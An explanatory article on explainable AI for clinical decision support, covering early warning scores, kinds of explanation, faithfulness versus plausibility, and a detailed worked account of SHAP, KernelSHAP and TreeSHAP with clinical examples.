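# Explainability methods for clinical decision support: SHAP, natural-language explanations and why no single method dominates

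## Clinical decision support, and what an explanation is supposed to do

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that takes data about a patient and gives a clinician a risk estimate, an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation. The earliest systems, in the late 1950s, applied rules written by people. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes modern systems, in which a machine-learning model processes the electronic health record and a screen shows the clinician the result. Many of these models are too large for anyone to follow by reading them, so developers often add an explanation of why the model gave its output. The field that designs and tests these explanations is called explainable AI (XAI). One of its most widely used methods, SHAP, gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction.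 In a newer approach, a language model writes an explanation in ordinary sentences on request. Researchers still disagree about what a clinician needs from an explanation and whether any one method can provide it.

### An alert on the ward

Up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate during their stay, and hospitals use early warning scores to identify them early. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such score. Whenever a new observation enters a patient's record, eCARTv5 uses 97 inputs, including age, vital signs, laboratory results, nursing documentation and recent trends, to estimate the probability that the patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours. It calculates this probability with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the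 errors of those before it. The software then rescales the probability to a score from 0 to 100.

Clinicians can calculate older scores without a computer. The UK's Royal College of Physicians published the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012. It awards points for respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, systolic blood pressure, pulse and level of consciousness, according to *Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System to Decrease Clinical Deterioration*. A nurse can add up the points and see at once which vital sign raised the total. NEWS2, the successor to NEWS, is the standard for adult patients across NHS England, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. By contrast, the Epic Deterioration Index, a product of a large American health-records vendor, relies on software that recalculates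 it every 15 minutes, and *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* notes that the company has not published its structure.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared these scores on 362,926 hospital stays. The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a random patient who went on to deteriorate scores higher than a random one who did not. eCARTv5 reached 0.895, NEWS 0.829 and the Epic index 0.808, so NEWS, which anyone can work out by hand, did better than one opaque model and worse than the other. Four of the nine authors also worked on eCARTv5. All three scores raise many false alarms. At a threshold that catches about half of the deteriorations, transfer or death followed within a day in 17.3% of eCARTv5's alarms, 9.5% of those from NEWS and 6.3% of those from the Epic index. Some of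 the other patients may have escaped because staff treated them in time, but a nurse should still expect no transfer or death within a day after about five in six eCARTv5 alarms.

### Why a clinician may want reasons

That nurse may want to check the score before waking a doctor. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, found that senior staff treated the system's output as a hypothesis and went back to the patient's curves for evidence, especially when the case was ambiguous. An explanation may also help clinicians decide what to do next. One participant wanted to see the "change and slope" of the indicators, because a score alone does not show how urgent the case is.

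Explanations are less useful for treatment decisions than they seem. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* that an explanation of a predictive model describes associations the model has learned, not causes. Low blood pressure may account for much of a patient's risk score, but raising it will not necessarily lower the risk.

The case for explanations is stronger when the aim is to catch errors. Padmanabhan and colleagues retell two well-known cases. A pneumonia detector had learned to rely on marks in the X-rays that differed between hospitals, and a risk model had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of complications, because the asthma patients in its data had received more aggressive care. An accurate explanation of either model could have shown a doctor the fault. Clinicians also have to answer for their decisions, apart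 from any legal duty. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects survey questions, including one about whether the explanation would help to justify a decision to patients and colleagues.

Some authors doubt that a clinical decision support system (CDSS) needs to come with explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) takes up the ethicist Alex John London's argument that a well-designed clinical study can justify using a CDSS, just as trials justify prescribing drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. On this view, even finding out which kinds of patient the tool gets wrong is a matter of measuring its performance. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, partly agree. They think an explanation is unnecessary where mistakes have no serious consequences,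 or where study and real use have already shown that the system can be trusted. They argue that explanations are needed when the formal problem leaves something out, as when a system optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether the patient will stick to the treatment.

The ward alert has that kind of gap, because it predicts transfer to intensive care, which staff decide on, as a stand-in for the patient getting worse. A trial also gives an average result, while the nurse has to pick the one real alarm out of six. But London rightly puts the burden of proof on those who say an explanation helps with that choice, and showing that clinicians would like one isn't enough.

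### Kinds of explanation

NEWS is an interpretable model because its structure explains its predictions. eCARTv5 needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after training. Some of these procedures are model-specific and use the internals of one type of model, such as the splits in a set of trees. Model-agnostic procedures, including SHAP in its general form, need only the model's inputs and outputs. An explanation is local if it concerns one patient's prediction and global if it concerns the model as a whole. Churpek and colleagues published a global explanation for eCARTv5, a ranking of variables with the highest respiratory rate of the past 24 hours at the top. This ranking cannot explain the score of an individual patient, whose breathing may be normal.

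Researchers draw the line between interpretable and post-hoc methods in different places. Gambetti and colleagues classify attention weights (numbers inside a transformer network that set how much each part of the input counts) as built-in interpretability, while Padmanabhan and colleagues classify them as post-hoc. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that whoever makes it still has to test.

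Suppose a 74-year-old woman, two days after bowel surgery, scores 95. The families of explanation differ in the question they would answer about her.

- Feature attribution: which inputs moved her score, and by how much? In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, average risk is 10% and the patient's is 15%, and the method divides the difference into +2 points for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for medication (how SHAP arrives at such numbers is a matter of averaging over every order in which the inputs could be added).
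- Heat map: where in the image did the model find its evidence? If she has a chest X-ray, a method such as Grad-CAM colours the regions that counted most towards the prediction.
- Counterfactual explanation: what would have had to be different? It might state that with a respiratory rate of 18 instead of 26 she would have stayed below the alarm threshold.
- Rule: under what conditions does the model almost always give this output? A method called Anchors looks for a short if-then statement, say fast breathing together with a high oxygen requirement, that holds the prediction in place whatever the other inputs are.
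- Similar cases: "who does this patient look like?", as Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025), in *From Explainability to Action*, phrase it. The system shows earlier patients with comparable records and what became of them.
- Natural-language explanation: why this output, in words? A template can put the attributions into sentences, or a language model can write a free-text rationale, in which it argues for the output in its own words.

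A perfect answer to one of these questions can be useless to someone asking another. For example, a doctor who wants to know what usually happens to such patients cannot learn that from an attribution chart, even a flawless one.

### What a good explanation has to do

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) sets out five criteria based on earlier literature, pilot tests and a study in which 30 neurosurgeons tried a prototype for grading brain tumours. The criteria were written for medical images, but they can be applied to ward data with little difficulty.

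Understandability means that clinicians can read the explanation without technical knowledge. Clinical relevance means that it fits the way they reason. A radiologist first finds a feature and judges whether it is abnormal, then weighs diagnoses, so a map that only shows which parts of the image influenced the model does not go beyond the first step. Kandala and colleagues similarly object that a SHAP plot gives a psychiatrist in a 15-minute consultation just more data to interpret. They also call SHAP's output technically faithful, but they don't test this. Jin and colleagues use understandability and clinical relevance to choose the form of explanation, and their other three criteria to choose a technique within that form.

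Truthfulness, which most authors call faithfulness, means that the explanation reflects what the model did. Informative plausibility means that explanations tend to look reasonable when the model is right and odd when it is wrong. Doctors accept or reject a model's output depending on whether the explanation agrees with what they know, which is safe only if explanations have this second property. Jin and colleagues argue that truthfulness has to come first, because without it a doctor may reject correct advice when the explanation looks odd, or accept wrong advice because someone has tuned the explanation to please doctors.

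An explanation method that passes testing at one hospital may fail at another. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) found that the link between a plausible heat map and a correct prediction varied by hospital and reversed for one type of network.

The last of the five, computational efficiency, is whether the explanation arrives in time to be useful. In tests by Jin and colleagues, some methods took at most 10 seconds per heat map, while one that estimates Shapley values by sampling took about 30 minutes, long enough for the Epic index to change twice.

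Two further criteria matter on a ward. First, an explanation should be stable, changing little when the input or the model changes trivially. If a heart rate of 93 instead of 92 reorders the reasons, the night shift will get a different explanation for the same patient. Second, clinicians should make better decisions with the explanation than with the output alone. Over-reliance, in which clinicians follow the system when it is wrong, counts against an explanation.

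### Plausible but unfaithful

Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. A faithful explanation can be more valuable because it is implausible, as when a heat map highlights a hospital's label on the X-ray film. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) reports an example of this. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, an examination question about a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her blood pressure was 88/55 and her pulse 55. She was alert and oriented, insisted that she was fat, and refused fluids and meals. The model had to choose the best long-term treatment and explain its choice. The researchers collected 50 responses and noted which facts the explanations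 presented as influential. They then used a second language model to remove one fact at a time from the question, and measured how much the distribution of answers changed using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes.

| Fact in the question | Shift in answers on removal | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
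| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A doctor would find these explanations plausible, since low blood pressure, a slow pulse and refused meals are expected in a case of anorexia. Yet the explanations never mentioned the fact that influenced the answers most. This is a single question, and its overall faithfulness score, a correlation of −0.27 between influence and mention, has a credible interval from −0.75 to 0.22. The example shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

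Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any summary of a complex model leaves something out. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task and type of input.

### What each kind of evidence can measure

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real experts on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and they recommend using explanations from human colleagues as the baseline. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, for instance by asking participants to predict the model's output from an input and an explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and computes a proxy for explanation quality instead. Gambetti and colleagues advise against relying on lay participants in medicine and accept proxies only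 for early prototypes. However, the 31 human evaluations in their survey were small, typically with fewer than 25 clinicians.

| Criterion | Evidence that can measure it | Evidence often mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Interviews, think-aloud sessions, tasks that test comprehension | Clinicians' liking for the format |
| Clinical relevance | Interviews, observation of use | Agreement with textbook risk factors |
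| Faithfulness | Proofs, deletion tests, artificial data with a known answer | Clinicians' ratings, better decisions |
| Informative plausibility | Correlation between plausibility and correct output, at the hospital concerned | Plausibility ratings alone |
| Computational efficiency | Timing, set against the wait clinicians will tolerate | Speed on a research server |
| Stability | Proofs, repeated runs, small changes to the input | Consistent answers from the model |
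| Effect on decisions | Experiments with and without the explanation | Reported trust or confidence |

A proof establishes what a method must or cannot do for every model that meets the proof's assumptions. It can rule out a use of SHAP without any testing on patients, but it cannot show whether a doctor understands a SHAP chart. Computational tests apply to one model and one dataset. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) gives a simple example of a deletion test. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, answered a question about a newborn with facial malformations and a heart defect, and cited both as reasons. The answer changed when the researchers removed the heart defect from the question, but not when they removed the facial malformations. An unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the cited reason played no part, since the rest of the case may have been enough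 to support the answer.

Experiments with clinicians can show that an explanation improves decisions, but not that it is faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. User ratings can't establish faithfulness either, because judging it requires knowing how the model works, and people who knew that would not need the explanation.

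Surveys and interviews record what clinicians understand, want and believe about their own behaviour. Observing clinicians at work in a hospital shows what they do when nobody has asked them to study the screen, including whether they open the explanation. Without a comparison group, however, observation cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the alert.

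## How SHAP divides a prediction among a patient's features

A NEWS total is easy to divide among the vital signs because each contributes its own points. Most machine-learning models don't simply add up a separate contribution from each feature. For example, a high level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, may raise the predicted risk more in an old patient than in a young one. Part of the increase is then due to lactate and age jointly, and SHAP is a rule for dividing that part between them.

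### The Shapley value

The rule is older than modern machine learning. According to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. It solves a problem in game theory: several players earn a payoff together, and somebody has to decide how much of it each player is worth. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the answer as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To apply this to a prediction, treat the patient's features as the players and the predicted risk as the payoff. The Shapley value of feature *i* is then

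$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of the model's *n* features, and *S* is any group of features, of size |*S*|, that leaves out *i*. The value function *v*(*S*) gives the model's output when only the features in *S* are known, so the square bracket is the change in predicted risk when *i* joins the group. The exclamation mark is a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1). The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* when the features arrive in random order (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). So φᵢ is the change that feature *i* makes, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

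Shapley proved that only this formula has all of the following properties.

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the gap between this patient's risk and the risk with no features known. No part of the gap goes unexplained.
- Symmetry: two features that would change the risk equally in every combination get equal numbers.
- Null player: a feature that changes the risk in no combination gets zero. A bed number that the model ignores should not appear among the reasons.
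- Additivity: if a hospital's risk score is the sum of two models, each feature's contribution to the score is the sum of its contributions to the two models.

The names of these properties vary from paper to paper. For example, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) uses "additivity" for the property listed above as efficiency.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the method SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Sarpong and Commey credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with an earlier method that also divided the difference between an expected output and the actual one. Lundberg and Lee noticed that six existing methods all produce the same kind of explanation, a starting value plus one number per feature. One of the six is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around one patient.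 Lundberg and Lee proved that, among all explanations of this form, only Shapley values combine efficiency (which they call "local accuracy"), a zero for missing features, and consistency. Consistency means that if developers change the model so that lactate adds at least as much as before in every combination of features, lactate's number cannot fall.

The formula that paper gives for classic Shapley values is a better reference than the one in its main theorem, which uses the weights for groups without feature *i* in a sum over groups that contain it.

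Both proofs assume a value function, which defines what the model outputs when a feature is unknown. They guarantee a unique division for a given value function, but they don't establish which value function to choose.

### A patient with three features

Imagine a model that predicts deterioration from lactate (L), age (A) and heart rate (H), and a patient for whom it gives these risks:

| Features known | Predicted risk |
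|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| L | 0.30 |
| A | 0.15 |
| H | 0.12 |
| L and A | 0.40 |
| L and H | 0.38 |
| A and H | 0.18 |
| All three | 0.52 |

The patient's risk is 0.42 above the starting value, and SHAP divides this difference among lactate, age and heart rate. SHAP can add these three features in six orders. If it adds lactate first, then age, then heart rate, the risk goes from 0.10 to 0.30, then to 0.40, then to 0.52, so lactate adds 0.20, age 0.10 and heart rate 0.12. The same calculation applies to the other five orders.

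| Order of arrival | Lactate adds | Age adds | Heart rate adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, A, H | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| L, H, A | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| A, L, H | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| A, H, L | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| H, L, A | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| H, A, L | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.265 | 0.090 | 0.065 |

Every row adds up to 0.42, and so do the averages. The formula gives the same result with fewer terms because it combines the orders that put the same features before lactate. For lactate, it gives ⅓ × 0.20 + ⅙ × 0.25 + ⅙ × 0.26 + ⅓ × 0.34 = 0.265.

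Deriving these numbers another way shows why only one division satisfies the four properties. The 0.42 can be split into pieces according to which features each piece needs. Lactate alone adds 0.20, age alone 0.05 and heart rate alone 0.02. Lactate and age together add 0.30, which is 0.05 more than the sum of their separate effects, so 0.05 belongs to that pair. By the same calculation, 0.06 belongs to lactate and heart rate, and 0.01 to age and heart rate. The last 0.03 appears only when all three are known. Under the null-player property, a feature gets no share of a piece that doesn't need it. Symmetry and efficiency require each piece to be split equally among the features it needs, and additivity allows the shares to be summed. Lactate therefore gets 0.20 + 0.025 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.265. Sarpong and Commey sketch the general proof, which follows similar steps.

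SHAP's equal split of an interaction between two features is a fairness convention. If lactate is more dangerous in older patients, nothing in the model or the body makes half of the extra danger attributable to age.

### Removing one feature at a time

A simpler method avoids all the averaging. Occlusion-1 takes the complete patient, resets one feature to a reference value, leaves everything else alone and records how much the prediction changes. The definition in Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format*, comes to this in the notation above:

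$$\text{Occlusion-1}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

For lactate this is 0.52 − 0.18 = 0.34, for age 0.52 − 0.38 = 0.14, and for heart rate 0.52 − 0.40 = 0.12. The three numbers add up to 0.60, although the risk rose by only 0.42.

The surplus of 0.18 is joint risk that Occlusion-1 counts more than once. Resetting lactate removes the 0.05 that lactate shares with age, and resetting age removes the same 0.05 again. The risk shared by only two features totals 0.12 and is counted twice, and the 0.03 that requires all three features is counted three times. The surplus is therefore 0.12 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.18.

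Occlusion-1 can also give features too little credit. If either of two infection markers is enough to trigger an alert and a patient has both, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero. Lundberg and Lee tested people's intuitions with a sickness score that is 5 for a fever alone or a cough alone, 2 for both together and 0 for neither. For a patient with both, SHAP gives each symptom 1. Occlusion-1 would give each −3, because removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 members of the public to divide the score between the symptoms and found that their answers agreed better with SHAP than with the other methods tested, which did not include Occlusion-1.

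Rago and colleagues give an example with a real model, QCancer, a regression tool that estimates cancer risk for general practitioners. For a fictitious 65-year-old woman who smokes heavily and has indigestion, difficulty swallowing and no appetite, it estimates a 31.9% risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer. The reference patient is a healthy 40-year-old woman. The six largest Occlusion-1 values range from +30.8 percentage points for difficulty swallowing to −2.2 for body mass index. They add up to about 108 points, so a clinician who read them as shares of the 31.9% risk would be badly misled.

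Taken one at a time, though, Occlusion-1 values have a plain meaning that SHAP values lack. Each is the change in the model's risk if that one input were absent or ordinary. Without the difficulty swallowing, QCancer would put this woman's risk at 31.9 − 30.8 = 1.1%, below the 3% at which UK guidelines advise referral for suspected cancer. For the three-feature patient, if the laboratory mixed up the lactate sample and the true value is ordinary, the model's risk falls by the Occlusion-1 value, from 0.52 to 0.18. Subtracting the SHAP value, which is lactate's share of the prediction, gives 0.255, a risk the model does not produce for any combination of these features. Neither method shows whether the patient's real risk would change.

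The two methods give the same result when a model has no joint effects. For NEWS, both would return the patient's points for each vital sign minus the reference patients' average points for that sign.

### How software computes the values

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every group of features. Each feature is either in a group or not, so *n* features make 2ⁿ groups. That is 8 groups for the three-feature patient, 32,768 for the 15 inputs in the cancer example and about 1.6 × 10²⁹ for the 97 inputs of eCARTv5. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, software has to estimate the values or use the model's structure to calculate them.

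The simplest estimate draws random orders of arrival and averages what each feature adds. It is right on average, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets more out of each run of the model by turning the problem into a regression:

1. Draw a sample of feature groups.
2. For each group, keep the patient's values for the features in it, fill in the rest from reference patients, and record the model's output.
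3. Find the starting value and the one number per feature whose sums come closest to those outputs, giving some groups more weight than others.
4. Report the fitted numbers as the SHAP values.

The method depends on the weights. A group *S* gets the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

where the tall bracket is the number of different groups of that size. Groups with one feature, or with all but one, count most, because they show most directly what a single feature does. With 15 features, a group of one weighs about 1,700 times as much as a group of seven. The weight is infinite for the empty group and the full group, so the fit has to match the starting value and the patient's actual prediction exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every group included, the regression returns the exact Shapley values. LIME also fits a weighted regression, but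 its designers chose the weights by judgement, and its numbers need not add up to the prediction.

In the three-feature example, the six remaining groups all get the same weight, one third, and the regression returns 0.265, 0.090 and 0.065. SHAP values reproduce the complete prediction exactly but only roughly match the model's output for smaller groups of features. The fitted sum for lactate alone is 0.10 + 0.265 = 0.365, while the model's output is 0.30. The sums for the other five groups are also too high, by 0.04 to 0.075.

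With many features, KernelSHAP can use only a small sample of the groups, so two runs on the same patient can give different numbers. TreeSHAP removes this problem for models built from decision trees. Lundberg and colleagues start from a slow version that sends the patient down the tree once for each group of features. At a split on a feature in the group, the method follows the patient's branch. At any other split, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training patients went each way. With n features, this takes 2ⁿ passes.

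The fast version sends all the groups of features down the tree at once. At each split, it tracks the fraction of groups that goes down each branch, separately for each group size because the Shapley weights depend on size. At the end of each path, it calculates how much the value there raises or lowers the attribution of each feature used along the path. Because of the additivity property, it can process the trees one at a time and sum the results.

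For *T* trees with up to *L* end points and a depth of *D*, the work grows with *T* × *L* × *D*² instead of *T* × *L* × *n* × 2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of features. One model in the paper predicts death over 20 years from 79 features, using 6,765 trees with a depth of at most 4. It needs fewer than two million basic steps per patient, compared with more than 10³⁰ for the slow version. The result is exact and identical on every run. On data with 333 features from patients with chronic kidney disease, Lundberg and colleagues estimate that model-agnostic sampling would have needed almost two days of processor time to reach a comparably stable result.

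An earlier shortcut for trees skips the averaging, so a feature's credit depends on its position in the tree. The shortcut follows the patient's path and credits each feature with the change in expected output at its own split, which amounts to using a single order. Suppose a tree raises an alarm only if lactate is high and blood pressure is low, and each is true of half the patients, independently. For a patient with both, the lactate split at the top raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5, and the blood pressure split raises it from 0.5 to 1. Blood pressure gets twice the credit only because it is lower in the tree. SHAP averages over both orders, so each feature gets 0.375.

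### Who the reference patients are

The starting risk of 0.10 is the model's average output for a set of reference patients, called the background data. A model usually cannot run with missing values, so the software fills them in from this data. To find the risk with only lactate known, KernelSHAP replaces each reference patient's lactate with this patient's value, runs the model on the altered records and averages the outputs. When features are correlated, as height and weight are, some altered records may combine values that no real patient has.

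Sarpong and Commey call this the interventional value function. With a single reference patient, like the healthy woman in the cancer example, it needs no averaging. The conditional value function instead averages only over patients who resemble this one in the known features. Lundberg and Lee's original definition uses the conditional version, which KernelSHAP approximates with the interventional one. TreeSHAP offers both. By default it approximates the conditional version from the training patients' paths through the trees, so it needs no separate reference set. The two versions agree if the features are independent, but clinical measurements rarely are.

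The choice of reference patients can greatly change an explanation. Suppose the hospital compares the three-feature patient with patients who all have her lactate level, instead of with ordinary ward patients. Their ages and heart rates still vary as they do on the ward. The starting risk is now 0.30, the model's output when only her lactate is known. Lactate therefore contributes nothing further, and age and heart rate divide the remaining 0.22.

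| | Compared with ordinary ward patients | Compared with patients who have the same lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Lactate | +0.265 | 0 |
| Age | +0.090 | +0.120 |
| Heart rate | +0.065 | +0.100 |
| Predicted risk | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Both columns explain the same model's prediction for the same patient, yet the most important reason in one is missing from the other. Both are correct, but they compare her with different patients. The left column shows why she is at higher risk than most people on the ward, and the right column shows why she is at higher risk than others with a high lactate. An intensive care doctor, whose patients nearly all have abnormal results, may well want the comparison on the right. Many charts give only a base value, so the reader has to guess which patients it represents. Sarpong and Commey argue that studies should report the reference along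 with the attributions.

### Probability and log-odds

Many SHAP charts show contributions to the log-odds rather than to the probability. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Models made of gradient-boosted trees usually add up their trees' outputs in log-odds and convert the total to a probability at the end. TreeSHAP normally explains the total before that conversion, so a bar marked +0.5 adds 0.5 to the log-odds, not 50 percentage points to the probability. It raises a patient's predicted probability from 10% to about 15%, or from 50% to about 62%.

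Suppose for simplicity that the three-feature patient's risks come from a single reference patient. Converted to log-odds, they give SHAP values of 1.45 for lactate, 0.50 for age and 0.33 for heart rate. Adding log-odds multiplies the odds, so lactate multiplies the odds by 4.28, age by 1.64 and heart rate by 1.39. Together they multiply the odds by 9.75, from 1 to 9 up to 13 to 12. The joint effects are also smaller in log-odds. Depending on the order in which the features are added, lactate adds between 0.20 and 0.34 in probability, a difference of 70%, but between 1.33 and 1.60 in log-odds, a difference of 20%. Much of what looks like interaction between risk factors therefore comes from the probability scale. This also helps explain how the cancer patient's Occlusion-1 values could add up to 108 points, since risk regressions generally add on a logarithmic scale and their factors multiply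 one another.

In this example, lactate's share of the total is almost the same on both scales, but in other cases the ranking of features can reverse. Suppose the predicted risk is 2% with only feature X known and 1% with only feature Y known. When a third feature is also known, the risk is 50% with X and 53% with Y. Y then has the larger SHAP value in probability, but X has the larger one in log-odds, because the gap between 1% and 2% is smaller than the gap between 50% and 53% in probability but larger in log-odds.

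Converting finished bars from one scale to the other does not fix this. Lundberg and colleagues note that there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for a non-linear transformation of the output. They designed a separate version of TreeSHAP for transformed outputs, which compares the patient with one reference patient at a time and averages the results. They used 200 reference patients to get stable values.

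### Reading the charts

A waterfall plot explains the prediction for one patient. It starts at the base value, and each feature's bar moves the total up or down until it reaches the prediction. For the three-feature patient, the plot would climb from 0.10 to 0.165 with heart rate, to 0.255 with age and to 0.52 with lactate. The intermediate totals are running sums of SHAP values, so they can differ from the model's output when only those features are known. With only heart rate and age known, the output is 0.18, not 0.255.

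Padmanabhan and colleagues show a waterfall plot for a patient from a heart disease dataset. The patient's type of chest pain lowers the prediction by 0.15, the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram raises it by 0.14, and all the contributions sum to −0.19. The paper describes the patient's risk as about 36% lower than average, which is correct but easy to misread. The prediction is 19 percentage points lower, which is 36% of the average of roughly 53%.

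A force plot shows the same information in one horizontal bar. Features that raise the risk are on one side, features that lower it are on the other, and the two sides meet at the prediction. The width of each segment shows the size of the feature's contribution, and only the widest segments have room for a label.

SHAP bar plots come in two kinds that look alike. A local bar plot shows how much each feature raised or lowered one patient's prediction. A global bar plot shows the average size of each feature's contribution over many patients, ignoring its sign. A long global bar for heart rate therefore means that heart rate has a large effect on predictions on average, but doesn't show whether it raises or lowers them.

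A beeswarm plot shows the individual SHAP values that the global bar plot averages. Each feature has a row, and each dot in it is one patient, placed horizontally by that feature's SHAP value for that patient. Colour shows whether the patient's measurement was high or low. If the high values gather on the right, a high measurement goes with a higher predicted risk. In the plot for the 20-year mortality model, which covers 14,407 people, Lundberg and colleagues point to the long right tails of many medical tests, for which most people's dots lie near zero and a few lie far out. A test like that ranks low in a bar plot but can still be the main reason for one person's score.

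The same paper also plots a single feature's value against its SHAP value, with one dot per person. In the mortality model, people with a systolic blood pressure of 180 have quite different SHAP values for that reading, because the model links high blood pressure with more added risk in younger people than in older people. A fixed table of points for blood pressure could not show this difference, since it would give everyone with the same reading the same points.

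### From the operating theatre to hospital admission

Prescience, one of the first medical systems to show such explanations, estimates the risk that the blood oxygen saturation of a patient under anaesthetic will fall to 92% or lower within the next five minutes. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017; published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018) describes the system. The team again used gradient-boosted trees, which they trained and tested on records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals.

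Its short display shows how much each feature multiplies the odds. In one example, a normal pulse multiplies the odds by 0.75, a low tidal volume (the amount of air per breath) by 1.4, a high body mass index by 1.9 and everything else by 1.2, which makes the odds 2.4 times the typical level. A more detailed display is an early form of the force plot, with purple segments for features that raise the risk and green ones for features that lower it. Rotating this plot and repeating it for every time point gives a running record of each feature's contribution. In one operation, the risk jumps, the segment for tidal volume widens at the same moment, and the patient's oxygen then falls. The breakdown is more useful in practice than the total because an anaesthetist can adjust the ventilator but not the patient's weight.

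Five anaesthetists judged replayed operations with and without Prescience. Their AUROC for predicting hypoxaemia in the next five minutes was 0.66 unaided and 0.78 with Prescience, while Prescience alone reached 0.81. They saw the risk estimate and its explanation together, so the gain may have come entirely from the estimate. The University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) reported that the team planned further refinements before the system could be used in operating theatres. Hypoxaemia prediction was still a research subject in 2026, when *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues) studied it in children, using past records.

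Patients who are well enough to leave hospital often stay because nobody has arranged the care they will need next. In *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, Duckworth, Burns and colleagues (2025) trained a gradient-boosted tree model for University Hospital Southampton in England, using 51,754 hospital stays of more than two days. At admission, the model predicts which of four NHS discharge pathways the patient will leave on, from Pathway 0 (no further care) to Pathway 3 (long-term intensive care). It uses information the hospital already has by then, such as age, means of arrival, main complaint, earlier stays and earlier discharge plans.

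The model's AUROC for distinguishing patients who would need further care from those who wouldn't was 0.915. Adding the clinicians' first assessment raised this to 0.936. The combined version identified more of the patients who left on Pathway 2 than clinicians alone did (41% against 15%), and more of those who left on Pathway 3 (49% against 40%). It also gave more false alarms, correctly recognising 88% of the patients who needed no further care, compared with 98% for clinicians. However, fewer than half of the stays had a clinical assessment within 24 hours, so many patients would have no early plan without the model.

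Duckworth and colleagues explain the model with TreeSHAP. Each feature has a separate SHAP value for each of the four possible pathways, and their global bar plot stacks these values in different colours. Arrival transport, for instance, matters far more to predictions of Pathway 0 than to predictions of the other pathways. They suggest that staff use explanations for single patients to decide what to look up. If the model unexpectedly predicts Pathway 3 and the main contribution comes from discharge history, a nurse can check that history instead of relying on the explanation alone, and may find that the patient went home last time with a lighter care package and now needs more.

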